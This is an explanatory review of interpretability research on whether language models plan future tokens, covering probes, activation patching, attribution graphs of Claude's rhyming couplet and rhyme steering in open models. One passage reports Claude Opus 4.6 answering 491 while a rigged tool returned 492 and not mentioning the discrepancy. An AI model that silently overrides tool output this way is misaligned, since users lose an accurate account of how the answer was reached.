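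Probes can often predict a model's final answer before the model has written any of its reasoning. In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) trained a linear probe to predict which option Llama 3.1 8B would eventually choose, using the hidden state at the last token of the prompt in layer 18 of 32. In one example question, one option says that osteoclasts deposit bone and the other says that they resorb it. The model writes an explanation before it answers, and the first word of that explanation, "Osteoclasts", fits both options.

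On a set of science questions called ARC, the probe matched the model's eventual answer 88% of the time. On other datasets it did much worse, so the researchers let it abstain. They adapted conformal prediction, a family of methods that use held-out examples to control a classifier's error rate on similar new ones. If $c$ is the probability the probe gives its favourite option, they looked for the lowest threshold $q$ at which

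$$\frac{\text{held-out examples with } c \ge q \text{ that the probe gets right}}{\text{held-out examples with } c \ge q} \ge 0.9$$

If $c$ reached the threshold on a new question, the system returned the probe's prediction and skipped the explanation. Otherwise the model wrote out its reasoning as usual.

Across 27 datasets, this saved 65% of the forward passes on average, though only 4.7% on the worst dataset. Accuracy fell by at most 1.34 percentage points and rose slightly on average. On multiple-choice and sentiment datasets kept out of the probes' training, the savings were 81% and the average loss of accuracy was 2.3 points. So in many of these cases, the written explanation made little difference to the accuracy of the final answer.

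But the probe may have been detecting something about the input rather than the model's coming answer. Suppose the task is to say whether a film review is positive. The model's hidden states will contain information about the review's tone, and a probe can use that information to predict the model's answer because the model usually gets such questions right.

The rise in accuracy supports this suspicion. The system's accuracy can change only on questions where the probe and the model disagree, so on the datasets where it rose, the probe was right more often than the model on those questions. It was better at finding the correct answer than at predicting the model's mistakes. Ashok and May also found that the probe tended to mispredict the model on questions the model got wrong, although this could also happen because those questions were hard.

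The probes' success with other behaviours varied widely. On a set of harmful and harmless requests, they made confident predictions about whether the model would refuse in 83% of cases, and more than 90% of those predictions were right. Whether a request is harmful is largely clear from the request itself. It was harder to predict whether the model would make a mistake in JSON, a structured data format. The probe made no predictions on one of three datasets, and its agreement with the model fell as low as 84%, which shows that the 90% target isn't a guarantee. Probes for whether the model would give a low-confidence answer typically made a prediction in only about 4% of cases. These results are roughly what one would expect if the probes relied mainly on properties of the prompt.

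The two groups disagree about whether a probe can tell in advance that an answer will be wrong. Ashok and May found that their probes were close to random on multiple-choice questions. They suggest that the information isn't there, because recognising a wrong answer would require knowledge the model lacks. Dong and colleagues report scores well above chance on a similar measure, which they call "answer confidence" although they predicted whether the answer would be correct. Both groups used ARC and a set of medical exam questions, but Dong and colleagues allowed non-linear probes and picked the best layer for each task, which may explain the difference. Their probes could also have learned which kinds of question a model tends to fail.

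Both groups found that probes did better on larger models. Ashok and May compared Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. Dong and colleagues compared models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found the trend within each model family, but probes didn't always do better on a large model from one family than on a smaller one from another. Larger models are also better at the tasks themselves, so the trend could again be because they process the prompt better.

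### The coming paragraph

In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried to recover the text of the next paragraph rather than predict a label. They took the hidden states of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct at the blank line between two paragraphs and turned them into text in two ways. First, as in *Future Lens*, they transplanted the states into an otherwise empty prompt and let the model continue. Second, they used a linear map from the states to the vectors of SONAR, a separate system that converts text into vectors and back.

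They then measured how similar the recovered text was to the real paragraph, using a score on which closer meanings come nearer to 1:

| What the text came from | Average similarity |
| --- | --- |
| An empty prompt | 0.20 |
| The transplanted states | 0.43 |
| The first five tokens of the real paragraph | 0.50 |
| The linear map and SONAR | 0.55 |
| The whole preceding text | 0.82 |

The states at the break were therefore about as informative as the first five tokens of the paragraph, and much less informative than the full preceding text, from which the model could write a new version of the paragraph.

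The linear map mostly recovered subject matter. A language model judged 76% of the map's texts to be at least in a related general area, compared with 43% for the transplant and 4% for the empty prompt. But it judged that only 3% of the map's texts shared details with some supporting facts, compared with 15% for the transplant. The transplant often missed the subject entirely but was sometimes quite accurate.

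The researchers also tried to recover an outline of the whole document from the model's state at the end of the user's prompt. The judge found that 54% of the outlines matched the document's subject at least moderately, but only 24% shared even minimal detail with the document. A prompt normally makes the subject of the answer clear, so matching the subject is weak evidence that the model had an outline. The researchers call the results at this scale relatively weak.

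### When the information appears

The next topic can become readable quite suddenly. Pochinkov and colleagues had Google's Gemma-2-9B write pairs of paragraphs on unrelated topics, such as blockchain followed by Mayan architecture. They applied the transplant at each token around the paragraph break and compared the result with the second topic. Over 20 pairs, the similarity averaged 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. They took this as moderate evidence that the model is "relatively myopic" and mostly deals with one paragraph at a time.

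However, a model doesn't need to carry a topic in every hidden state. In a related experiment, the prompt asked for a paragraph about cleaning a house and then one about either kidney disease or monster trucks. The second topic is in the prompt, where attention can access it throughout, so the network can retrieve it at the paragraph break. A reading from the middle of the first paragraph could therefore miss the topic even though the model has access to it.

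Dong and colleagues also applied their probes at successive points in a response. Predictions of the story character and of whether the answer would be correct were good at the start, got worse in the middle and improved near the end. The researchers suggest that models begin with an overview, then concentrate on local wording, and finally combine the two. But the information might also have been in a different form in the middle, or at earlier positions that the probe wasn't reading.

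Ashok and May found a similar pattern within the prompt. On one reading-comprehension dataset, a probe on the first quarter of the question predicted the final answer at close to chance. Its accuracy improved gradually, then jumped at the last few tokens before the model had to start writing.

### Measuring the horizon without a probe

A probe's score depends on what the probe has learned as well as on what the state contains. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, cite this as a reason to avoid probes when measuring how far ahead a model's computation reaches. When they tried probes for comparison, the scores could depend heavily on the scale and complexity of the probe's target, and did not necessarily reflect how much information the states shared. A probe might do worse on distant tokens just because those tokens are more varied.

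Their alternative was mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. They trained small models with the architecture of GPT-3 Small and then proceeded as follows:

1. They ran a model on the beginning of a text and collected the hidden states from every position and every layer except the last. For one task, this came to about 135,000 numbers per text.
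2. They trained a separate network to compress all those numbers into one of 256 codes, from which it could roughly reconstruct the originals.
3. They trained another network to compress the final-layer state at each later position into one of 64 codes. This state determines the probabilities of the token that the model writes next.
4. They counted how often each early code $a$ occurred with each later code $b$, and calculated

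$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

5. They divided each result by the largest one in the same comparison, because the absolute values depend on the choice of codes.

If the two codes are independent, then $p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b)$, so every logarithm is zero and the mutual information is zero. If there are four equally likely later codes and knowing the early code always narrows them down to two equally likely ones, the mutual information is one bit.

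In the first task, the model continued strings of symbols from an artificial grammar in which most rules concern nearby symbols. Ten tokens ahead, the shared information had fallen to about a fifth of its initial value. It fell just as quickly in a model more than twice the size.

The second task was to find a path through a network. The prompt listed the connections in random order, and the model had to write a route from node 1 to node 2. On routes with two nodes in between, the early states shared more information with the step that produced the second of these nodes than with the step that produced the first. On routes with four nodes in between, the shared information also stayed fairly high across the later steps. The researchers compare this to how a person might solve the puzzle backwards from the goal. But they point out that the node next to the goal may be less uncertain given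 the list of connections, so the result doesn't establish that the model worked backwards.

They repeated both tasks with models trained to predict several future tokens at once, and found no consistent difference.

Each path-finding puzzle had two correct routes with no intermediate nodes in common, and a decoy that led away from the start but never reached the goal. The researchers tested whether a model that wrote one correct route had also kept information about the other. For the puzzles the model solved, they compared how much its early states revealed about the unused correct route and about the decoy. The ordinary model's states contained 7.6 times as much information about the unused route as about the decoy on the shorter puzzles, and 1.45 times as much on the longer ones.

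The prompt contained the connections for all the routes, so copying it would not favour the correct route over the decoy. The experiments on forking tokens left open whether a model can represent more than one outcome before sampling determines which one it writes. This result bears on that question, because in these small models information about a second correct answer was present before the first token of the route.

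The method gives only averages over a dataset, so it can't show what a model represents on a particular prompt. The compressing networks also have to learn their codes, so the estimate still depends partly on something outside the model. Shared information between early and later states is only an association, and doesn't show that the early states caused the later ones through anything like a plan.

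### Predictable text without a plan

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that reading future tokens from a model's state is not enough to show planning. They imagine a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. When it has just written 6, its state presumably contains that number. A probe could learn to predict 12, the number three places ahead, from that state. But the model only has to add 2 each time, so it doesn't need to represent 12 until it gets there.

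*Parascopes* counts a model as planning at a given scale if information about content at that scale is readable from its internal state before the model writes it. By this definition, the counting model plans. The paper acknowledges that a sufficiently complex probe might infer a plan that isn't there, but even a simple probe could read the counting model's upcoming output, for a reason unrelated to planning.

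A probe can appear to predict a model's answer when it is only predicting the next word. For example, if a prompt asks for a yes-or-no answer in French or English, a probe that detects only the language can tell "oui" or "non" from "yes" or "no" without detecting the decision. To prevent this, Dong and colleagues required the property they were predicting to be independent of the first token, and had models write some analysis before answering. The probe could still use clues in the prompt. If a story opens beside a pond, a probe may predict a frog because the prompt mentions the pond, as a reader would.

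Dong and colleagues gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence introducing a new animal. One story began with a big car named Dependable, and in the model's sentence Dependable drove down the highway and met a chatty parrot. From the model's state at the end of the prompt, their probes could predict better than chance which of four common animals would appear. The stories are a good test because researchers can also change the state and see whether the animal changes.

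Hanna and Ameisen repeated this with 1,000 stories and got similar results for Llama 3 8B, with scores of 0.6 to 0.7 out of 1 in every layer except the first. Two of the newer Qwen-3 models scored close to 0.6, and the others scored below 0.5. They then used activation patching, pairing each prompt with another that had produced a different animal. In every layer, they replaced the hidden state at the first prompt's last token with the one from the second prompt. If the information the probe had found determined the animal, the model should have written the second prompt's animal.

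It did so in fewer than 10% of cases for every model. In most cases the animal didn't change. Some of the successes may have been accidental, because the patch also forced the model to begin with the first word of the other continuation, and a different opening can lead to a different animal.

The researchers add that the models' sentences did little to prepare for the animal. In one, a family is polishing a car when "a small, curious fox" runs into the garage. Many other animals are small and curious, so the model could have written everything before "fox" without having chosen a fox.

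This is good evidence against treating the animal read from the model's state as a plan, but it doesn't show that the state had no influence. Llama 3, the only model in the experiment that Dong and colleagues had also used, responded to the patch more than the others. Hanna and Ameisen also note that several features might contribute to the choice, in which case an experimenter would have to change them all. The patch changed only one position, so the model could still attend to the rest of the prompt, including the story's first sentence, and could have used it to arrive at the original animal again. Dong and colleagues had left the causal question open and included intervention experiments in their future work.

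Unlike the patching in the animal experiment, the transplants in *Future Lens* and *Parascopes* did change what the model wrote, probably because they went into prompts that were empty, unrelated or specially optimised, which gave the model little else to use. In the animal experiment, the model also had a complete story prompt, and it usually followed that instead of the transplanted state. A hidden state can thus contain enough information to produce the coming text on its own, yet have little effect on that text in normal use.

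## How does a model write toward a word it has already chosen?

The carrot couplet gave a different result from the story animals. When researchers changed Claude's state at the end of the first line, the second line ended in a different word, and some of the words before it changed too. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how this happened in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

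### From "grab it" to "rabbit"

Individual neurons in a language model are hard to interpret because most respond to several unrelated things. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a substitute network that replaces Claude's neurons with 30 million units called features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to something recognisable, such as a word, a sound or a topic. The researchers labelled each feature by looking at texts in which it was active.

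They then used the substitute network to draw attribution graphs. Each node is an active feature, and an arrow between two features shows how much the first raises or lowers the second. The researchers started from a word Claude had written, traced the arrows backward, removed features that contributed little and grouped similar ones by hand.

Important parts of the graph for "rabbit" were at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. Features active on "it" activated features for rhymes with "eet", "it" and "et", which then activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break. At the end of the second line, these "rabbit" features strengthened other features that make "rabbit" the next token. The researchers had expected Claude to look for a rhyme only at the end of the line. In that case, the graph should have shown features for sound and features for meaning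 coming together just before "rabbit".

These were ordinary word features rather than special planning features. The researchers also used a "green" feature from a different poem, which responds to the word "green" in all sorts of texts, even when it is misspelled. Such a feature is part of a plan because it is active before the word appears and affects what the model writes from there on.

### Changing the ending

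An attribution graph describes the substitute network, so it gives only a hypothesis about Claude. To test the hypothesis, the researchers changed the features in Claude itself. They first edited the state at the line break and measured the probability of the last word. Suppressing the features for planned words and rhyme sounds, or adding features for other words and sounds, strongly affected that probability.

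Next, they tried the edit at different tokens, one at a time, suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" and adding "green". This affected the last word only when they did it at the line break.

That is a little surprising, because adding a "green" feature just before the last word would seem to affect the output most directly. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) found that similar edits to small open models worked almost only at the position right before the rhyme. Jacopin points out that this result is compatible with a model that picks its rhyme at the last moment. In Claude, the position where the edit worked was several words earlier.

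Lindsey and colleagues drew a second graph, for "like" in "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", to find out whether the planned word also affected the words leading up to it. The "rabbit" features at the line break strengthened features that are active before comparisons such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Claude used a different transition here, one that suited "habit".

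Anthropic's researchers also had Claude write the whole second line again, 500 times for each edit. When they suppressed "rabbit", Claude wrote a new line ending in "habit". When they added "green", it wrote a line ending in "green". Anthropic describes this line as sensible, although it no longer rhymed.

Finally, the researchers added "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and Claude ended its line with the added word in 70% of cases. One poem began "The silver moon casts its gentle light". Without an added word, Claude continued "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "rabbit" added, it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit", and with "green" added, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

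Other lines were less convincing. After "There once was a bot named Claude", adding "green" produced "who tried to be helpful and green", where nothing leads up to the last word. The researchers also list a line ending in "hare" as a success for "rabbit". Perhaps the feature represents the animal more than the exact word, or the researchers counted near misses as successes.

### Two conditions for planning

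Hanna and Ameisen drew on this case to distinguish forward from backward planning more precisely, and they call it latent planning only when a model does both. Suppose a model has read $n$ tokens and represents some word or concept $t$. The model plans forward if this representation causes it to output $t$ at position $n+k$, where $k > 1$, so $t is not the next token. It plans backward if the representation also causes it to write a context that makes $t$ a fitting continuation.

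Their example of the difference between forward and backward planning is the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may already represent "Austin" when it has read only as far as "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later, which would be forward planning. It would be backward planning only if the representation also caused the model to write "is", which is unlikely because "is" would come next whatever the capital was.

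A formula shows which condition each of the Claude experiments tested. Let $r$ be the state at the line break, either as Claude computed it or as the researchers edited it, and let $m$ be the words between the line break and the last word. The probability that the line ends in $t$ is then

$$P(t \mid r) = \sum_m P(m \mid r)\, P(t \mid m, r)$$

The state can affect the ending in two ways. It can change $P(t \mid m, r)$, the probability of the last word given the words before it, and it can change $P(m \mid r)$, the probability of those earlier words. The second effect counts as backward planning if it favours words that lead to $t$. Measuring the last word after a fixed beginning tests the first effect, and the experiment on "like" tested the second.

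The 70% figure is for $P(t \mid r)$ as a whole. A model could score well on it by writing an ordinary line and forcing the added word in at the end, as in "helpful and green". Maar and colleagues measure the preparation separately in their work on open models. They take the second lines that a model wrote under steering, have the last word generated again, and count how often the new word belongs to the rhyme family they had steered toward. Lindsey and colleagues give no comparable figure for the 25 poems, so their evidence for backward planning comes from the carrot couplet and a handful of sample lines. (They also report that Claude worked backward from a suggested answer when it wrote out its reasoning on a maths problem.)

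### How much the poem study can show

Adding a word to Claude's state tests whether Claude will follow a plan inserted by someone else, not how often it makes one itself. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. They suggest that the 30 million features may not include the planned word, or that Claude may not always plan, but they can't distinguish between these explanations with their method.

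The poems are also a favourable selection. Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. Even the successful graphs capture only part of the computation. Wherever the substitute network's results differ from Claude's, the researchers add a correction that they can't interpret. The substitute network also doesn't replace attention, so the graph uses the attention patterns from Claude's own run. It can therefore show that information from the line break reached a later word, but not why the later position attended to the line break, which is a large part of how a plan would work.

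Editing Claude itself avoids some of these problems. If suppressing "rabbit" makes Claude end a line with "habit", the edited state affects what Claude writes, even if the graph was incomplete. But a very strong edit can produce misleading results, and Jacopin notes that the study doesn't quantify the strength of its edits in the poem.

Jacopin also points out that the test of different positions used a single poem and one hand-picked "green" feature. The choice of feature can greatly affect the result. In one small open model, Jacopin raised the target word's probability 3.5-fold with one feature and 33,860-fold with another, though even then it stayed below 1%.

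Neither Claude 3.5 Haiku nor the substitute network is public, so as of September 2026 nobody outside Anthropic had checked the full position test. Attempts to find the same mechanism in open models have had mixed results. The study is good evidence that Claude planned the ending of this couplet. The effect of the edit at the line break, the lack of an effect elsewhere and the rewritten lines all fit planning, and we would not expect them from a model that chose its rhyme at the last moment. The study is much weaker evidence about how often Claude plans.

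### Where the plan is stored

People sometimes object that a language model can't store a plan the way a person can keep an unwritten ending in mind, because it carries nothing from one token to the next except the text. On this view, the model picks a good next word at each step based only on the text so far, and it would pick the same word if somebody else had written that text.

A model's stored keys and values depend only on the text, but they can still hold a plan. In the couplet, the features for "rabbit" and "habit" were part of the state at the line break. When the researchers edited that state without changing the text, the probability of the last word changed. If Claude had worked out the ending again at each step without using what it had computed at the line break, the edit would have made no difference.

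Other experiments support this. *Latent Introspection* (2026) is the clearest case because it changed only the stored states. It added a direction representing a concept to the states of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model, only while the model processed the first turn of a conversation. The model could detect the change later, even though the wording of that turn was fixed.

A model can also store information until it is needed. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports an experiment in which researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that they might have planted a thought in its internal state, and added a pattern for "lightning" while it was reading the user's message. Claude wrote "lightning" where its reply had to name the thought, but the pattern didn't make it write the word earlier. A planned rhyme has to work similarly, since "rabbit" should affect the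 whole line but appear only at the end.

A model can follow a stored result even when the visible text contradicts it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. An attribution graph showed that the model had worked out an answer ending in 91 while reading the question. When it wrote its reply, it attended more strongly to that earlier result than to the tool's output.

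The network's design limits how it can use a stored plan. At each layer, a later position can read only what earlier positions had computed by that layer. So for "rabbit" to influence the choice of "like", the network must arrive at "rabbit" at the line break with enough layers left for the later position to read and use it.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) found that this transfer happens around layer 30 of Google's open model Gemma-3-27B, where a few attention heads (the separate units that make up an attention layer) copy information about the rhyme from the last word of the first line to the line break. They could change the second line's rhyme by replacing the state at the last word before that layer, or the state at the line break after it.

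The network also can't later revise the state stored at the line break. If random sampling produces unexpected words in the line, the features for "rabbit" and "habit" don't change, and any new plan has to form at a later position.

### The same couplet in a newer Claude

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for the planned rhyme in Claude Opus 4.6, a larger and newer model, using what they call a natural language autoencoder. It turns a hidden state into a description in ordinary English, and consists of two networks that start as copies of the model under study. The first receives a hidden state $h$ and writes a description of it. The second sees only the description and tries to reconstruct the hidden state. If its reconstruction is $\hat{h}$, training reduces the average error

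$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2$$

The idea is that a description must contain much of the information in the hidden state if the second network can rebuild the state from it. To measure this, the researchers compared the error with that of always guessing the average state $\bar{h}$:

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and guessing the average scores 0. The trained systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

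Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied its method to the line break after "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The resulting description suggested that the verse was about a rabbit and included possible endings such as "Because he was a greedy rabbit". It also mentioned "habit". But the paper points out that some of the description was made up, such as the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which it attributed to a text that contained nothing like it.

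A more serious reason for doubt is that the network that writes the descriptions is itself a capable language model, so it might guess "rabbit" from traces of "carrot" and "grab it" in the hidden state, even if Opus 4.6 had not yet chosen that word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the network could in principle infer things that the state doesn't contain. Its early training may encourage such guesses, because it learned from summaries in which another Claude model was prompted to describe what a language model would use to predict the coming text.

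The researchers therefore tested whether the description could be used to change the rhyme. They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese" throughout the description. They had the second network turn both versions into hidden states and took the difference, $\Delta = \hat{h}_{\text{edited}} - \hat{h}_{\text{original}}$. Then they added this direction to Opus 4.6's own state at the line break, with a strength $\alpha$:

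$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha\, \lVert h \rVert \frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

In one case, the model now wrote "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". At strengths of 0.5 and above, no line ended in "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" were the most common endings. But fewer than 80% of the lines ended in either word, and the researchers put the overall success rate at only about half. Some lines did not make sense, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

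This shows that the state at the line break can affect the rhyme in Opus 4.6, but the researchers note that the edit may simply have made the model more likely to write "mouse". When they replaced the whole state at the line break with the one reconstructed from the edited description, Opus 4.6 didn't change its rhyme. They suggest that the plan may matter most at a different layer, that it may be spread over several tokens, or that the reconstruction may have lost it.

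The same replacement did consistently produce "mouse" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the plan. This result supports the original study with a method that doesn't depend on that study's 30 million features.

For Opus 4.6, the evidence comes from a couplet that Anthropic published in March 2025, so the model may have seen it in training. If so, it might have remembered the ending instead of working out a rhyme, though it could still have used the remembered word to plan the line.

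## How common is such planning, and how far ahead does it reach?

Researchers have also looked in open models for the kind of planning found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and their conclusions seem to conflict. Maar and colleagues call implicit planning "a universal mechanism" and report it in models with only a billion parameters. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that planning several tokens ahead is rare even in a 14-billion-parameter model. However, the studies differ in what they count as planning.

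### One word ahead

To write "an accountant", a model has to choose the article before the noun. Hanna and Ameisen tested this choice in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They gave each model a finished example followed by a description such as "Someone who handles financial records is" and checked which article it predicted. Of their 458 descriptions, 105 called for "an".

Every model did well when the correct article was "a", the more common one in English. The two smallest models always predicted "a". Accuracy on "an" rose with model size, and only the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of those cases right.

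To find out whether the noun influenced this choice, Hanna and Ameisen broke the models' internal activity into features, much as Anthropic had done with Claude, and looked at the word "is" for features tied to the expected noun. In the largest model, features for "accountant" were active there. Turning such features off made "an" less likely. Multiplying their activity by five in cases that a model had got wrong made "an" much more likely, while boosting random features didn't help. Turning the noun features off or boosting them had little effect on "a", presumably because the models write it by default.

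The "accountant" features might also promote "an" directly, because the two words often appear together. To test this, the researchers froze all the other features, so that the noun features could act only on the output. Boosting the noun features then hurt as often as it helped, so most of their influence must have passed through other features, such as ones that promote "an". This is backward planning from a noun to the word just before it.

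In a similar task, the text read "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", and the model had to write "is" before "1". Models with fewer than 8 billion parameters mostly failed. But when given the wrong verb, the small models still wrote the right number, as in "there are 1 dog". They could do the subtraction, but the result didn't affect their choice of verb. The larger models' success also counts against the idea that a model just treats "an accountant" as one long word, because "is 1 dog" is much less plausible as one.

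A model that plans one kind of word ahead may not plan another. In Spanish, where the article must match the noun's gender, no Qwen-3 model got more than 60% of the feminine articles right. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models learn to plan piecemeal, with different mechanisms for different patterns.

Maar and colleagues ran a related test on 23 open models. For pairs of nouns such as "elephant" and "whale", they computed the average difference between a model's hidden states on questions answered by one noun and on questions answered by the other. In all 23 models, adding this difference near the end of a new question shifted both the noun and the article in the expected direction. This may not show that even very small models plan a word ahead, because questions answered by "an elephant" differ from questions answered by "a whale" in the article as well as the noun. The added difference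 could therefore contain the article itself, and affect "an" without going through the noun. Hanna and Ameisen avoided this problem by choosing features for their connection to the noun.

### To the end of a line

The main experiment by Maar and colleagues used couplets. The models came from Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families and had between 1 and 32 billion parameters. For each pair of rhyme sounds A and B, the researchers took the difference between the average hidden states $\bar{h}_A$ and $\bar{h}_B$, over 85 first lines per sound, and added it at a single token of new first lines ending in A:

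$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + 1.5\,(\bar{h}_B - \bar{h}_A)$$

They used whichever layer and token worked best, and sampled 1,000 second lines for each pair of sounds. Making the edit at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model. All but two models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced a correct one, and those two rhymed badly to begin with.

To test whether the earlier words in the second line led up to the rhyme, the researchers deleted the first line and the second line's final word, then had the model complete the second line. In one example, the first line ended in "brick", and the model's second line was "And stood for years, enduring every trick". If the model sees only "And stood for years, enduring every" and again writes "trick", it can't be choosing that word to rhyme with "brick".

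In all the models, the new last word had the original rhyme sound more often than by chance. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as well as ordinary lines led to theirs. In one example, the first line ended in "wing" and Gemma2 9B continued "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered toward "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

This is much broader evidence of preparation than the few sample lines from Claude. But the test removes only the last word, so a single well-chosen word before it, such as "golden", is enough to pass. The steering direction may also encode subject matter as well as sound. Lines that end in "night", "light" and "bright" probably share a subject, and a line that drifts toward that subject will tend to end in one of those words.

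In Gemma2 9B, the preparation seems to start late. The researchers traced most of the steering effect to two attention heads. In four couplets, copying only these heads' outputs from the steered run into an ordinary run reproduced between 59% and 93% of the effect on the model's choice of continuation. The heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second, but they usually strongly affect the next token only near the end of the second line.

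The models also seem to prepare for a sound more than for a particular word. When the researchers tried to steer between the rhyming words "night" and "light", they changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B. They suggest that planning for a specific word may emerge in larger models, such as Claude.

Jacopin raises a problem with comparing the 23 models. The difference $\bar{h}_B - \bar{h}_A$ had a length of 4.0 in a small Llama model and 116.1 in a small Gemma model, so multiplying it by 1.5 may be a weak edit in one model and a strong one in another. When Jacopin repeated the steering, one Llama model rhymed half as often, while a Gemma model rhymed more often. These differences weaken any ranking of the models by how much they plan, but not the finding that the edit changed the rhyme in each of them.

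### Looking up a rhyme at the last moment

A model could respond to this kind of steering without planning. Suppose it writes most of the second line without regard to the rhyme, then attends to "fright", the last word of the first line, and picks a word that rhymes with it. If researchers have edited the state at "fright", the model will use the edited sound and end the line differently.

Let $r$ be the edited state, $m$ the words in the middle of the line, and $t$ the last word. The edit then affects $P(t \mid m, r)$ but not $P(m \mid r)$, and the new rhyme appears just as it would if the model had planned it.

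Hanna and Ameisen found a similar mechanism in the larger Qwen-3 models. Late in the second line, features that mark the approaching end of a line become active and cause the model to attend to the end of the first line. Attention then brings forward features for the rhyme's vowel and final consonant, and these features promote words with those sounds.

The researchers tested each part of this account. When they strengthened the near-end features early in the line, most of the models produced a rhyme more than two words too soon, sometimes repeatedly, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". When they suppressed those features, the larger models rhymed less than 20% of the time on couplets that they had all rhymed correctly before.

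They then edited the rhyme features at the end of the first line. In the models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, the second line ended with the new rhyme about 40% of the time. Without the edit, the largest model rhymed about 60% of the time. The edit also changed the words in the middle of that line more than random sampling would.

But the new words didn't lead to the new rhyme any better than the old ones. To show this, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both the original line and the new one, and had the model finish each of them while they continued to steer it. If $m_{\text{old}}$ and $m_{\text{new}}$ are the two beginnings, they compared

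$$P(t \mid m_{\text{new}}, r) \quad\text{with}\quad P(t \mid m_{\text{old}}, r)$$

and found almost no difference. So the models satisfied the condition for forward planning but not the one for backward planning.

Maar and colleagues found preparation in every model, including Qwen-3 models, but with a different test. They deleted the first line and measured whether $m$ alone makes the rhyme more likely than chance, so even a weak hint in the last few words would count. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and the steering in place, so the middle words had to make the rhyme even more likely than these strong influences already did. Their method also missed many rhyme features, and the missed features could have continued the preparation for the old rhyme.

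Both results are consistent with a model that retrieves the rhyme late in the line and adapts a word or two to it. Neither gives much evidence that these models choose the whole line to fit its ending. The results for the two larger Qwen-3 models leaned slightly toward backward planning, though, so the ability may have been starting to appear.

### Where the rhyme is stored

In Claude, the edit that changed the rhyme worked at the line break rather than at the rhyme word. Ma and Rui tested whether this was typical, using 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters.

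They first trained linear probes to predict the last word of a couplet from the hidden state at the line break, using 1,000 couplets for training and 200 for testing. As a control, they trained probes on ordinary text from the Pile, a large text collection, to predict the token a fixed distance ahead. On ordinary text, accuracy fell steadily with distance, and eight tokens ahead the probes did no better than a baseline based only on how common each token was. The last word of a couplet came eight tokens after the line break on average, but the couplet probes predicted it far better than the control probes predicted tokens at that distance.

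The rhyme information therefore isn't just what any hidden state contains about text eight tokens away. But a rhyme is easier to predict than most words, because the first line has fixed its sound. Comparing the line break with the first token of the second line is more telling. In the largest model of each family, the probe did clearly better at the line break. Among the Gemma models, this advantage grew from 0.11 with 1 billion parameters to 0.38 with 27 billion, on a scale from 0 to 1.

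Ma and Rui then used activation patching to test whether the models used this information. They gave a model a first line and the opening of a second, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright, and hoped that". When they replaced one hidden state with the corresponding state from a version whose first line ended in "fear", the model completed the second line with "someone would appear".

Patching the rhyme word redirected the rhyme in nearly all the models. Patching the line break worked only in Gemma-3-27B, where the new rhyme appeared in 63% of lines at the best layer. The 95% confidence interval was wide (48% to 78%) because there were only five pairs of prompts and rates for individual pairs varied from 40% to 90%. When the researchers replaced the states at the line break in every layer at once, the new rhyme appeared in 67% of lines for Gemma-3-27B and between 0% and 7% for the other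 13 models.

Llama-3.1-70B has more than twice as many parameters as the exception, but its rate was 2% at the line break and 75% at the rhyme word. The probe showed that its state at the line break contained the rhyme, but that state apparently had no effect on the rhyme the model wrote.

Ma and Rui found that five attention heads in Gemma-3-27B copy the rhyme to the line break. Replacing the output of any single head had no measurable effect, but replacing all five redirected 46% of the lines. In a stricter version, they passed along only the changes that came from the rhyme word, which redirected 57% of the lines, about nine-tenths of the effect of replacing the whole state. Random sets of heads had no effect.

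This model can find the rhyme in the last word of the first line as well as at the line break. Maar and colleagues blocked its attention to different parts of the first line, and it rhymed poorly only when they blocked both the last word and the line break. With just one of them blocked, it still rhymed well, but its lines didn't lead to the rhyme as well as when it could use both.

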